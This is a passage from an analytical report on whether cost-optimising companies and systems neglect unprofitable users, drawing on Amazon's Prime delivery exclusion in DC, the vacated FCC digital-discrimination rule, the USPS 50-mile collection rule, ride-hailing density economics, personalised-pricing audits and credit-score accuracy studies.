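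Amazon's service fell well below the standard it advertised, but whether this was neglect depends on the cause. If no reasonable precaution could have protected the drivers, the cause was danger, and even postal law excuses a carrier in exceptional circumstances. If Amazon could have sent drivers in pairs, or only in daylight, but decided that this cost too much, it was neglecting these customers. UPS and the Postal Service kept delivering to the same streets, which suggests that the danger was manageable, although drivers in Amazon's own trucks may have been easier to target. The public evidence favours neglect but is not conclusive. The case is a good test of the definition of neglect, but it adds little to the evidence about automated systems because the District does not say that software made the decision.

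Both areas are predominantly Black and have low incomes. Hadero also cites a 2016 Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Black residents of cities such as Atlanta and Chicago were about half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered same-day delivery. The District nevertheless sued for deception under its consumer protection law, so it did not have to prove anything about race. But it also accepted that Amazon could slow deliveries as long as it told people. Attorney General Brian Schwalb said the company had "every right to make operational changes".

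The case ended in a settlement on 1 October 2026. Amazon will pay $7.25 million in refunds and $1 million in penalties, according to Schwalb's announcement, which the Washington blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) reprinted in *DC AG*. Affected residents will get back nearly half of the membership fees they paid during the exclusion, which Amazon ended in April 2026. The settlement does not forbid another exclusion, but it contains safeguards to ensure that customers can make an informed decision about Prime if Amazon introduces one.

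Disclosure alone might not have solved the problem. If Amazon had emailed every member in the two ZIP codes in June 2022, members could have cancelled and saved $139 a year, and enough cancellations might have led Amazon to reverse its decision. But those who stayed would still have received only about a quarter of their packages within two days. The District said that people in these neighbourhoods have fewer shops nearby and are more likely to rely on Amazon, so cancelling would have been harder for them than for most customers. Disclosure would also have lowered the standard Amazon had to meet, because the only minimum was the promise in its own advertising. Amazon could have withdrawn that promise for the two ZIP codes with a single notice, which it could not have done with a minimum set by law.

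This does not mean Washington should have had a legal minimum for two-day delivery. The ordinary post still reached both ZIP codes, and even British law leaves timed parcels outside the universal service. If fast delivery is a convenience, honest notice and a refund are a reasonable remedy. They would be a poor remedy for slow delivery of prescription medicines, because a wait of several days could harm patients.

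### The broadband rule that the Eighth Circuit struck down

Broadband regulators tried to address neglect through discrimination law. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told the FCC to adopt rules that facilitate equal access to broadband, taking technical and economic feasibility into account. The rules had to prevent "digital discrimination of access" based on income level, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin. Because the list includes income, it covers many of the people whom a profit-seeking provider is most likely to leave out.

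The rule the FCC adopted in November 2023, by three votes to two, covered both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The FCC had found "little or no evidence" that intentional discrimination kept people from getting broadband, so banning only that would have changed very little. Under the rule, a provider whose neutral policy left a poor area with worse access had to prove that genuine technical or economic difficulties justified the policy. Nathan Simington, a dissenting commissioner, objected that companies would have to sacrifice profitability to advance the FCC's goals. The same objection can be made against any rule against neglect, since its purpose is to make companies provide some unprofitable service.

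In *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. Federal Communications Commission (FCC)*, the Eighth Circuit vacated the rule on 6 May 2026. The court held that the Act did not authorise liability for disparate impact. It reasoned that "discrimination" ordinarily means treating people differently on purpose, and that the Act lacks wording about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect", which the Supreme Court had relied on when it read disparate impact into older laws on employment and housing. The court also held that the FCC had gone too far by covering landlords, contractors and others who merely affect access. It added that companies must remain free to make "practical business choices and profit-related decisions". Neglect usually results from a profit-related decision, so a discrimination law that courts read this way will seldom cover it.

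Income may be a partial exception. A provider that used household incomes to decide where to upgrade its network, and skipped poor streets, might still be treating people differently because of their income. A provider that used expected revenue instead would be harder to catch, even if it skipped the same streets.

The court left the FCC with an "unfinished obligation" to adopt final rules that facilitate equal access. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that no federal rules were in force after the decision and that any new ones should deal only with disparate treatment. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, said the FCC would have to start again "with a tool that catches almost nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC’s Digital Discrimination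 Rules* (2026). Brendan Carr, who voted against the rule in 2023 and now chairs the FCC, welcomed the decision in the FCC's *Carr Applauds Decision Overturning Biden-Era ‘Digital Equity Rules’* (2026), arguing that the rule would have required companies to discriminate by race and had made the digital divide harder to close. The immediate loss to consumers was probably small because, as Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity* reports, the FCC had never used the rule against anyone.

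Even a broad version of this duty would have left gaps, because it concerns only how customers are treated relative to one another. The Act defines equal access as an equal opportunity to subscribe to a service that the provider already offers, at comparable quality, in a given area. A company that sold the same poor connection to everyone in a county would comply. The duty also wouldn't help a village outside every provider's service area, because the village would have no provider to complain about.

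### Why a floor needs no proof of motive

Hope Village, a mostly Black neighbourhood in Detroit, lost internet service for 45 days during the pandemic lockdowns. Community Networks lists this among the examples that campaigners presented to the FCC. Under a rule limited to intentional discrimination, residents would have to show that the company was slow because of their race or income, perhaps with internal messages or a pattern of faster repairs elsewhere. Under a floor that required repairs within, say, five days, they would need to show only when service failed and when it returned. It would not matter whether the company was prejudiced, short of engineers or using software that ranked repairs by revenue.

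This advantage grows as companies automate. The developers of a repair-scheduling system may never have heard of Hope Village, and the system has no motive for a court to discover. A floor also protects people neglected for reasons unrelated to any protected trait, such as a retired couple at the end of a long road. And it avoids Carr's objection, since a company can repair every line within five days without knowing anyone's race.

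A minimum standard of AI service needs clear legislation. American courts have not deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws since 2024, so a regulator could not safely rely on a general ban on discrimination to impose such a standard. Legislators would also have to be careful with exceptions, because a standard that companies could fall below whenever meeting it was uneconomic would not protect unprofitable users.

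### Inequality above the floor

The main objection to a minimum standard is that it permits large inequalities above it. If the law had required Prime packages to arrive within seven days, Amazon could have complied everywhere and still delivered within two days three times as often in the rest of Washington as in the two excluded ZIP codes. A company may also come to treat the minimum as all that its least profitable customers deserve.

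Supporters of a floor can reply that it adds to discrimination law, so a company that meets the minimum is still prohibited from treating people worse because of their race. Legislators can also limit the gap by tying the floor to what other people receive, as Congress did with its "reasonably comparable" standard for rural telephone service.

This reply is stronger for services whose users don't compete with each other. A parcel that arrives on Thursday is no less useful because someone else's arrived on Tuesday. But a floor is not enough when users do compete. If a tenant and a landlord both use AI systems to prepare for a dispute, the tenant may lose because the landlord's system is better, even if the tenant's is adequate.

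In the United States, discrimination law is also giving less protection to people whose service meets the minimum. Broadband Breakfast reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Justice Department removed it from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. People who get the minimum but much worse service than their neighbours, under a policy that never mentions race, now have fewer federal remedies than in 2023.

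## Evidence from routing, delivery and dispatch systems

In April 2025 the US Postal Service lengthened its delivery standards so that it could end afternoon mail collection at post offices more than 50 miles from a regional processing centre, a scheme it calls Regional Transportation Optimization. A regulator and two auditors have examined the case closely. The Postal Service had a universal service obligation throughout, so the case shows what can happen to costly users when an operator optimises for cost, even if it has a legal duty to serve them. The case is not evidence about how AI agents behave, because managers designed the scheme with the help of route-planning software and no AI agent took part. The Postal Service is also not a profit-seeking company, though it has to cover its costs mostly from postage.

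### How the 50-mile rule works

Most American post offices used to get at least two truck visits a day. A morning truck brought mail for delivery, and an afternoon truck took away the letters customers posted. Letter volumes have fallen so far that in fiscal year 2023 local trucks were on average only 21.4% full, according to the Postal Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Opinion on the Operational and Service Standard Changes* (2025). Under the new system, one truck does both jobs in the morning. Letters posted on Monday afternoon wait overnight and leave on Tuesday, 12 to 18 hours later than before.

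The Postal Service allows itself an extra day to deliver single-piece First-Class Mail (ordinary stamped letters and cards) from post offices far from their processing centres. The rule covers every office in a five-digit ZIP Code if any one of them is more than 50 miles by road from its processing centre. Bulk First-Class Mail from businesses is exempt. The Postal Regulatory Commission counts 24,413 covered offices, or 72% of the 33,699 that collect mail. The covered offices are on average 137 miles from their processing centres.

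The rest of a letter's delivery standard depends on the driving time between processing centres. The Postal Service allows two days for up to 7 hours of driving, three days for up to 24 hours, four for up to 45 and five beyond that. It adds the extra day if the letter comes from outside the 50-mile limit, up to a total of five days. A letter that has to travel ten hours between centres is due in three days if posted in the first centre's city, and in four if posted in a town 80 miles away.

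People near the centres gain something from this. Sorting no longer has to wait for trucks from distant towns, so the Postal Service could widen its driving-time bands by four hours, and some letters are now due sooner. Steve Hutkins, who edits the website Save the Post Office, told the Commission that slower service in distant places makes the faster service near the centres possible, and the Postal Service's own account of the mechanism supports him. This partly reverses the ordinary cross-subsidy, in which users who are cheap to serve pay for those who are expensive.

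### The projected savings

The Postal Service expected the truck changes to save $651 million a year. It had spent $2.82 billion on local transport in fiscal year 2023, and it estimated from a model of 23 sites that combining the trips would cut this by 33%, or about $930 million. It then counted only 70% of that to allow for problems. The expected savings equal roughly $27,000 a year for each affected post office and 0.8% of the Postal Service's operating expenses. The wider redesign, which also closes buildings and reorganises sorting, was supposed to save $3.6 billion to $3.7 billion a year.

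An earlier pilot, which combined trips in the same way but around smaller local centres, gave reason to doubt the estimate. *Network Changes*, a December 2024 audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General, found that transport spending in the 15 pilot regions rose by $7.13 million from the same period a year earlier. The Postal Service could not tell whether spending would have risen even more without the pilot, because it had not kept an accurate list of the offices it had changed.

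The auditors also found that First-Class Mail arrived late more often, especially for rural residents. In the six regions they analysed, fewer than 65% of rural customers' single-piece letters were arriving on time by July 2024, Supply Chain Dive reported. Some postal workers told customers to take their mail to a nearby office that still had an afternoon truck.

The Postal Service responded to the missed standard partly by adding a day to it, and told the Commission that the pilot's poor punctuality had informed that decision. One of its witnesses also complained that the existing standards had limited the Postal Service's ability to make "rational change". In engineering terms, the Postal Service relaxed a constraint. Its plan could not meet the service level within the budget, and it had the power to change that level.

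### What the regulator found

In January 2025 the Postal Regulatory Commission advised against the plan. It compared the old and new standards for each pair of origin and destination ZIP Codes. For single-piece First-Class Mail, 49.5% of pairs would get slower service and 4.5% faster. Where the mail started in a rural area, 64.0% of pairs would get slower service, compared with 38.3% elsewhere. By contrast, 49.0% of pairs would get faster service for advertising mail, and only 4.8% slower.

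The Postal Service objected to counting pairs, because a pair with ten letters a day gets the same weight as one with ten thousand. It counted letters instead and concluded that most of the impact would fall on urban communities, which is true only in the sense that urban people send most of the letters. By its own figures, 39.3% of single-piece letters would slow down, and rural areas sent 15% of all such letters but 25% of those that would slow down. So about 65% of rural letters would get slower service, compared with about 35% of the rest. The two methods give different estimates of the overall damage but almost the same result for who would be hit hardest.

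The harm was generally greater in more rural areas, but it eased in the most remote. When the Commission sorted areas into ten grades from most urban to most rural, the share of slower pairs rose from 47.0% in the first grade to 72.9% in the ninth, then fell to 67.4% in the tenth. The Commission suggested that service in the most remote places may already have been close to the slowest standard, so it could not get much slower.

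The Commission found that the Postal Service had never modelled its proposed scheme and had relied on the smaller pilot instead. It also had not built a model that covered trucks, sorting and building locations together, so it could not tell whether a saving in one would raise costs in another. The Postal Service chose the 50-mile limit by "business judgment" after trying 25 and 100 miles in the Richmond area. Its witness testified that it "did not determine that 50 miles was the optimal radius".

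The Commission also doubted that the Postal Service could measure the results. The new standards apply between five-digit ZIP Codes, but the Postal Service did not know how many stamped letters came from each one. It estimated the numbers from a two-week count in which carriers manually converted feet of mail into numbers of pieces, and it had already acknowledged that the data were inaccurate. Nobody could reliably tell whether a particular small town was getting the service it was due. The Commission recommended building and testing a better system before slowing any mail.

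Federal law forbids "undue or unreasonable discrimination among users of the mails". The Commission did not find a violation, but warned that it was a close call. One obstacle was that the prohibition applies only if rural and urban customers are "similarly situated", and distance from a processing centre may be a relevant difference. The distance that makes customers expensive to serve could therefore also weaken their claim to equal treatment.

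### The Postal Service's answer and the results so far

The Postal Service defended the plan point by point in its *Postal Service Response to Commission Recommendations*, repeatedly telling the Commission that this was "not a classroom exercise". It argued that 50 miles is a reliable stand-in for driving time and that one national rule is easier to run and explain. It said it had used the pilot model only to estimate savings and would plan the actual routes region by region. It would also keep some sorting at certain local centres so that more local letters could still arrive in two days.

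It is reasonable for a postal operator losing billions of dollars a year not to wait for a perfect model. But the Postal Service also said its testing had shown 50 miles to be an optimal trade-off, which seems inconsistent with its witness's testimony, and it had given the Commission no results from that testing. It denied any disparate impact beyond the effects of distance from the processing centre. Since distance from a city is much of what makes a place rural, the Postal Service was conceding most of the disparate impact on rural areas.

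Louis DeJoy, then the Postmaster General, wrote that he was "confounded" that the Commission had dismissed savings of nearly $4 billion a year as "meager", according to USPS's *Postal Service Responds to Postal Regulatory Commission's Advisory Opinion* (2025). His objection had some merit, since the full savings would have covered more than a third of the $9.5 billion the Postal Service lost in fiscal year 2024. But the 50-mile rule alone would have covered only about 7% of that loss.

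The Postal Service has introduced the rule anyway, region by region. Nearly 12,000 offices, about half of those the rule covers, have lost evening collection, according to Postal Times.

The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *U.S. Postal Service*, published in September 2026, found that the Postal Service had slowed its delivery standards in October 2021 and again in April 2025. It had also lowered its targets for the share of mail that meets those standards, and had missed most of the lower targets since 2021. A separate GAO report put on-time First-Class Mail at 91% in fiscal year 2022 and about 86% in 2025, even though the fiscal year 2022 changes had already given the Postal Service more time. GAO relied on oversight bodies and industry groups for its evidence on rural customers, and they said that the Postal Service's cost-cutting had affected these customers disproportionately.

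The USPS Office of Inspector General (2026) reached a similar view the same month. The Postal Service had cut its processing, transport and delivery costs, but its overall finances had not improved, and service had declined most noticeably in rural communities. The auditors wrote that the changes "coincided" with the decline. They were right to be cautious, because the Postal Service was reorganising its buildings at the same time. When it opened a new regional centre in Atlanta in early 2024, on-time delivery of three-day letters from Georgia fell from 67.4% to 42.5% within weeks. The Postal Service blamed poor execution. That failure also hurt city residents, and it happened before the 50-mile rule existed.

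The Postal Service told Walker (*USPS' cost cuts come with a price*, 2026) that it expected to meet a higher First-Class target for the year. It also agreed to GAO's recommendation to explain in its 2027 strategic plan how it will improve.

### What the mandate protected

The universal service obligation protected rural customers in the areas where American law sets specific rules, which are six-day delivery, the uniform stamp price and the closure of small post offices. The law doesn't set a delivery speed, and the Postal Service made delivery slower.

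Whether this counts as neglect depends on the minimum standard of service. Under the standard that applied before April 2025, the Postal Service is delaying mail from these places because collecting it sooner does not pay. Under the new, slower standard, only letters that miss the later deadline count as delayed. Either way, it is fairly clear that the cause is the small amount of mail most of these towns send, not their distance, since the Postal Service said it might keep an afternoon truck wherever an office had enough mail to need one.

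This gives premise 2 limited support. Users who were costly to serve did get worse service, but a public body short of money made the change through a published rule, after hearings in which critics could question its witnesses. A private company that gave the same job to a dispatch system might slow service to the same towns without announcing a rule.

### Economies of density

The half-empty trucks are an example of economies of density, where each customer becomes cheaper to serve as customers live closer together or use the service more. A truck that drives 80 miles to deliver 50 letters costs about as much to run as one that drives 80 miles to deliver 5,000. In ride-hailing, the scarce resource is the driver's time. Ghili and Kumar (2021), in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness*, modelled how economies of density affect where drivers work and looked for the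 effect in New York.

In their model, a driver between rides spends time in two ways. Idle time is the wait for a request, and it grows as more drivers share the same requests. Pickup time is the drive to the passenger, and it shrinks as drivers become more numerous, because one of them is more likely to be close by. The total wait is

W = n/λ + t/n

where n is the number of drivers in an area, λ is the number of ride requests per hour and t depends on the area's size. The model leaves out the time spent carrying the passenger. If every ride pays the same, drivers earn most where W is lowest, so they move between areas until it is equal everywhere.

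Suppose a platform has 96 drivers and two areas of equal size, a busy one with 240 requests an hour and a quiet one with 60. Pickup takes 80 minutes divided by the number of drivers in the area. If the drivers split four to one, like the requests, they would all wait about 19 minutes for a request, but pickup would then take about one minute in the busy area and four in the quiet one. Some drivers would therefore leave the quiet area, until the busy area had 80 drivers and the quiet one had 16. At that point, waiting for a request and driving to the pickup would take a total of 21 minutes in both areas. The busy area would have five times as many drivers as the quiet one, with only four times as many requests.

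| Situation | Drivers in busy area | Drivers in quiet area | Requests served in busy area | Requests served in quiet area | Rides per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers choose where to work | 80 | 16 | 95% | 76% | 274 |
| Platform places drivers to maximise rides | 69 | 27 | 94% | 90% | 279 |
| Platform half the size, drivers choose | 48 | 0 | 94% | 0% | 112 |

The bottom row shows why small platforms serve quiet areas worse. When requests and drivers are both halved, pickups take longer everywhere, but the delay is much worse where drivers were already scarce. Even with six drivers, the number that minimizes the time between rides there, drivers in the quiet area would have about 25 minutes between rides, compared with 23 in the busy area, so they all leave. Ghili and Kumar prove more generally that the gap in access between dense and sparse areas widens as a platform shrinks, and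 that it disappears as the platform grows without limit.

The middle row shows why a platform would want to correct the imbalance for its own benefit. A driver who leaves the quiet area makes pickups longer for everyone who stays. This doesn't affect the driver who left, but the platform loses rides. If the platform could place drivers freely, it would send 27 to the quiet area and complete five more rides an hour. But those drivers would wait 30 minutes between rides instead of 18, so the platform would have to pay them more per ride to stay.

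Ghili and Kumar find that a profit-maximising platform pays drivers more per ride in sparse areas. It also charges riders there more, but not enough to cover the higher pay, so it accepts a smaller margin on each ride. This resembles a partial cross-subsidy that no law requires. Riders in sparse areas still get less service at a higher price, and areas below a certain density get no drivers.

### The New York ride data

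This is hard to test because nobody records the rides that people wanted and did not get. App searches miss some of this demand, because people who never find a car stop looking. Ghili and Kumar got around the problem by assuming that most people who travel somewhere also travel back. If many more people arrive in a neighbourhood by Lyft than leave by Lyft, rides from there are probably harder to get or more expensive.

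Ghili and Kumar compared the number of rides leaving and entering each of New York City's 263 zones, using every Uber, Lyft and Via ride from July 2017 to December 2019. In July 2017, only about 60 people left Staten Island by Lyft for every 100 who arrived that way. Uber, which was about four times Lyft's size in the city, had no such gap. A year later, Lyft had grown and its gap had closed. Via, the smallest of the three, had a much wider gap. Across the city, busier zones had more departures per arrival, even after Ghili and Kumar controlled for borough and for whether the zone was residential or commercial.

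The comparison between companies is the most convincing part. If the gap arose only because Staten Islanders take the ferry to work each morning, it should have appeared for Uber as well. But the method cannot separate long waits from high prices, and even Staten Island is denser than most of the United States. Ghili and Kumar argue that if density matters in New York, it must matter in other places too. That is plausible, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a rural county.

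By one estimate, a platform needed between 3.29 million and 3.64 million rides a month to serve New York's outer areas as readily as its centre. Breaking up a large platform could therefore leave the outer areas with worse service, even if competition lowered prices elsewhere. Unlike cream-skimming, this can happen without any company targeting profitable customers, because dividing the same demand among more companies is enough to thin out each company's supply.

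### Whether apps made coverage better or worse

Taxi drivers who look for passengers on the street have to drive past them, which works in central Manhattan but hardly at all in a suburb with one fare every half hour. An app can match a driver with a passenger two miles away when neither would have found the other. Ghili and Kumar note that many studies, including one by Cramer and Krueger in 2016, examined how ride-hailing platforms improve on taxis, particularly through flexible prices and better matching. We can't infer from an average improvement how much of it reached thin markets. But Uber's results in Staten Island are evidence that a large dispatch system can serve a relatively sparse area without any obvious shortage.

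Whether the algorithm is to blame for poor service in outer areas depends on the alternative. Software has probably improved service compared with street taxis, but it may still fall short of what the same software would provide with a minimum service level. Ghili and Kumar found that good matching was not enough by itself, since all three New York companies had it but only the larger ones covered the outer areas well.

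A robotaxi company would decide where its cars go, with no drivers who could choose to work elsewhere. In the example above, that would raise the share of requests served in the quiet area from 76% to 90%. But the company could also exclude the quiet area entirely by setting a service boundary. If each car earned more downtown, the company would have little reason to send cars elsewhere until it had enough to meet all the demand there.

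### Separating the algorithm from the geography

Some of the disadvantage in these cases comes from geography, and no software could remove it. In the ride-hailing example, even the best placement of drivers leaves the quiet area slightly worse off, at 90% against 94%. Closing that gap would mean accepting fewer rides in total or paying for more drivers. Similarly, a truck has to cover 137 miles to reach the average post office outside the 50-mile limit, whoever plans the route.

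The Postal Service's rule caused harm beyond what geography made unavoidable. An office 51 miles away on a fast motorway can lose its afternoon truck while one 49 miles away on mountain roads keeps it. An office 30 miles away can lose its truck because another office in the same ZIP Code is too far out. The Postal Regulatory Commission thought that separate limits for each region could save more money and slow less mail. The Postal Service agreed that they could increase the savings but objected that they would complicate the work. Nobody knows how much of the rural harm was avoidable, because the Postal Service never compared the savings from different limits with the number of letters each would slow.

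More capable software could easily make that comparison, so the case is partly an argument for better optimisation. A good model might have identified many distant offices where keeping an afternoon truck cost little, but only if the Postal Service had required it to limit the number of slower letters. A model designed only to minimise transport costs might also have ended afternoon collection at offices less than 50 miles away.

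## Evidence from pricing and credit systems

Routing and dispatch systems mostly affect how long people wait. Pricing systems affect how much people pay, and credit systems can exclude them. A high price is evidence for premise 2 only if the seller charges it because the buyer is expensive to serve. The seller may instead be using market power, as when islanders have no other carrier, or varying prices at random to test how buyers react.

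### Few alternatives and little money

A seller's most profitable price depends on how strongly buyers react to a rise. Suppose each item costs c to supply, and sales fall by about e% whenever the price rises by 1%. If e is above 1 and stays the same at every price, the most profitable price is

p = c × e / (e − 1)

Suppose a stapler costs a retailer $10 to supply in each of two towns. The first town has a rival shop, so buyers leave quickly when the price rises. The price elasticity of demand (e) there is 5, and the most profitable price is $12.50. The second town has no rival, so e is 3 and the most profitable price is $15. The pricing software needs no data on the rival, because it can learn from past orders that buyers in the second town are more likely to keep buying when the price rises.

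Personal data can show more directly that a customer lacks alternatives. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gives the example of a ride-hailing company that charges someone more because they don't have a competitor's app on their phone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*.

The same method can lower prices for people with little money. Suppose an online course costs $10 per student to run. A hundred well-off people would pay up to $60 for it, and a hundred poorer people would pay up to $30. If the company charges everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $60, earning $5,000, and no poorer student enrols. If it can tell the groups apart, it offers the poorer group a price of $30 and makes another $2,000. A ban on personalised prices would shut the poorer students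 out again, unless the law also capped the price.

Many people have both little money and few alternatives, such as someone without a car in a town with one shop. Theory alone can't settle whether software would charge them more or less.

### Staples and the distance to a rival

In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* tested whether Staples, an American office supply chain, showed online shoppers different prices depending on where they lived. Reporters simulated visits to its website from more than 42,000 ZIP codes and looked up the same stapler each time, according to WORLD's *Only deal in town*. The price was $15.79 on some visits and $14.29 on others. The *Journal* also tested more than 1,000 randomly selected products. Palisades Hudson, a financial planning firm, reports that about a third varied in price, and that the discounted prices were 8% lower on average.

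Tow Center's *Price Discrimination in Online Commerce* reports that the factor most closely related to Staples' prices was the distance to a rival's store, which explained about 90% of the pattern. Shoppers near a competitor generally paid less. According to VentureBeat, Staples ended up charging more to less wealthy customers in rural and urban areas with few stores.

The companies the *Journal* investigated said their prices reflected the cost of doing business in different places, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*. That is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure, because a nearby competitor doesn't make a stapler cheaper to deliver. But remote places tend to be far from both warehouses and rival shops, so a correlation can't fully separate the two explanations.

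The Staples test is evidence of harm to people with few alternatives, including some rural people. It is weaker evidence of neglect, because the customers who paid more may have been more profitable. The harm was small, about $1.50 on a stapler, and anyone willing to check another website could avoid it.

*Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, by Vafa, Haigh and colleagues, reports a similar test using 33,000 ZIP codes that found three prices, apparently set by region. Online tutoring needs no delivery, so distance is unlikely to explain the difference. The regional variation doesn't establish that remote or poor customers paid the most.

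### One price for very different broadband

A uniform price can hide unequal service. For The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022), reporters looked up a random 10% of the addresses in each small census area on the websites of AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink, collecting 1.1 million offers. They then compared 848,618 offers in 38 cities where speeds varied. AT&T's cheapest plan cost $55 a month whether the household got 300 megabits per second or 0.768. Households with slow connections usually couldn't pay for faster service, because AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink sold upgrades only where the basic plan already offered at least 200 megabits per second.

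The Markup classed speeds below 25 megabits per second as slow. It counted a disparity when the share of slow offers differed by at least five percentage points between the poorest and richest quarters of a city. It found a disparity against lower-income areas in 92% of the cities. In Kansas City, Missouri, AT&T offered slow service to 54% of addresses in lower-income areas and 11% in upper-income ones.

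AT&T had told the FCC that it built fibre where households were densest, and that fewer people in some low-income communities signed up for broadband. The Markup therefore adjusted for population density, the number of competing providers and the share of households with broadband. A gap of at least five points remained in 26 of the 38 cities. Adjusting for sign-ups may have understated the gap, since some people probably don't subscribe because the service on offer is so slow. The Markup's statistical model predicted individual offers poorly, however, and did not include the cost of upgrading each street.

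The Markup's findings are evidence of harm, because the slowest AT&T plan was far below the 10 megabits per second that Britain guarantees. They are weak evidence about automated decisions, because the inequality arose from how companies chose which networks to upgrade. The Markup also left out rural areas, where building costs more, because including them would have made the comparison harder to interpret. Its findings are therefore about poor people in cities, who may or may not be expensive to serve.

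### Instacart, Uber and Lyft

More recent audits have tested whether different people are offered different prices at the same time. In September 2025 researchers asked volunteers to fill identical baskets simultaneously on Instacart, an American grocery platform. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports five tests of 18 to 20 products each, at stores in four cities. Of the 437 participants, 193 submitted records complete enough to analyse.

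About 74% of the products had more than one price. Among those, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7%. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that this could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, by applying the 7% to Instacart's own estimate of what such a household spends. The figure assumes that the same household gets the worse prices every time. Each test was a single session, so the tests did not measure whether people who saw high prices one week saw them again the next.

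The researchers found no statistically meaningful link between price and a shopper's age, race, gender, income or, where they asked about it, previous use of Instacart. With fewer than 200 usable records, they could have missed small differences. But their result fits Instacart's account that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random and did not use personal data. The tests used pick-up orders, or the store's own address, to keep delivery costs out of the comparison. The tests therefore show that prices varied, but they can't show whether people who are expensive to reach paid more.

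Random tests can still lead to unequal prices later. A retailer runs them to learn where sales hold up when the price rises, which may be in places with only one shop. Instacart states in its documents that its tools can target offers by how close a customer is to a competing store. Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

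FTC staff had already studied information from six companies that supply pricing tools, including Mastercard and McKinsey, according to Today's General Counsel's *FTC Report Examines Surveillance Pricing and Its Impact on Consumers* (2025). MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025) reports the staff's finding that sellers could use a shopper's precise location, browsing history and mouse movements to set individual prices.

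This evidence showed what sellers can do but did not measure what shoppers paid. The FTC (2025) described the results as initial findings from a study still under way, and BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) points out that the staff paper discussed only hypothetical uses. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objects that the agency rushed out what its staff had learned from a couple of months of documents.

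Ferguson now chairs the FTC, which voted 2–0 in August 2026 to propose a policy on personalised pricing. He said the agency could not ban the practice in all circumstances but could act against businesses that fail to disclose it to consumers, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Steptoe's *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me* reports that Maryland had gone further in April by passing the first American ban. As in the Amazon case, disclosure does little for someone who has nowhere else to shop.

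In June 2026 Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* described a similar audit of Uber and Lyft. In March and April, 174 volunteers checked fares on dozens of routes in 18 states, often within the same minute. The typical gap between the lowest and highest fare on a route was about 50%, according to *Uber and Lyft are charging different customers wildly different prices* (2026). ClickOnDetroit's *Consumer Reports investigates how Uber, Lyft use AI* (2026) reports that one rider saw a fare of nearly $95 for a trip between two Florida towns, while another saw about $66 for the same trip.

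The 50% figure overstates the difference most riders would notice. It compares the cheapest quote with the most expensive, so it tends to grow as more people take part. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that on a route from Chinatown to Queens in New York, three volunteers saw fares below $40 while the other 17 saw about $47.

Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) argues that these were different trips, priced under changing market conditions, and that personalisation played no part. Lyft also denies that it bases prices on who the rider is. Shifting demand could easily explain differences of a few dollars. It less convincingly explains why an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City cost $31, $50, $55 or $65, though the volunteers requested those fares only at roughly the same time. The published results show that fares varied, but they do not link higher fares to riders who are costly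 to serve.

### Thin files and noisy scores

Unlike a retailer, which knows roughly what an order will cost before accepting it, a lender finds out what a loan costs only when the borrower repays or defaults. Until then, the lender relies partly on a credit score, which predicts default from a person's borrowing history. People who have borrowed little have what lenders call a thin file.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) examined whether credit scores are less accurate for some Americans than for others, and how much that affects who gets a mortgage. They linked credit reports for 50 million people to property records and to marketing data about income and ethnicity. They defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter of their sample by estimated income, and inferred minority status from names and addresses.

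A rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or credit card, within two years. This is a rough substitute, since among approved borrowers it identified only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgages.

They then measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, separated people who defaulted from people who did not. Their main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones, which is 9% lower. It was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, which is 7% lower.

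One possible reason was that the scoring formula suits the majority and fits everyone else badly. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models, some of them using machine learning, from up to 219 items in the credit reports. They trained separate models for each group, then gave the groups equal weight in a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

The credit reports themselves were a bigger problem. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less informative for people who had defaulted before. Thin files, past defaults and little variety in loan types accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap. Much of the rest appeared among people with clean records, perhaps because their incomes were less stable and a first default was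 harder to predict.

### How noise turns away good borrowers

A sensible lender gives a noisy score less weight and relies more on what it knows about similar applicants. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender's estimate of an applicant is

estimate = average + w × (score − average)

where w = V / (V + N). V is the variance in how reliable applicants really are, and N is the variance of the noise in their scores.

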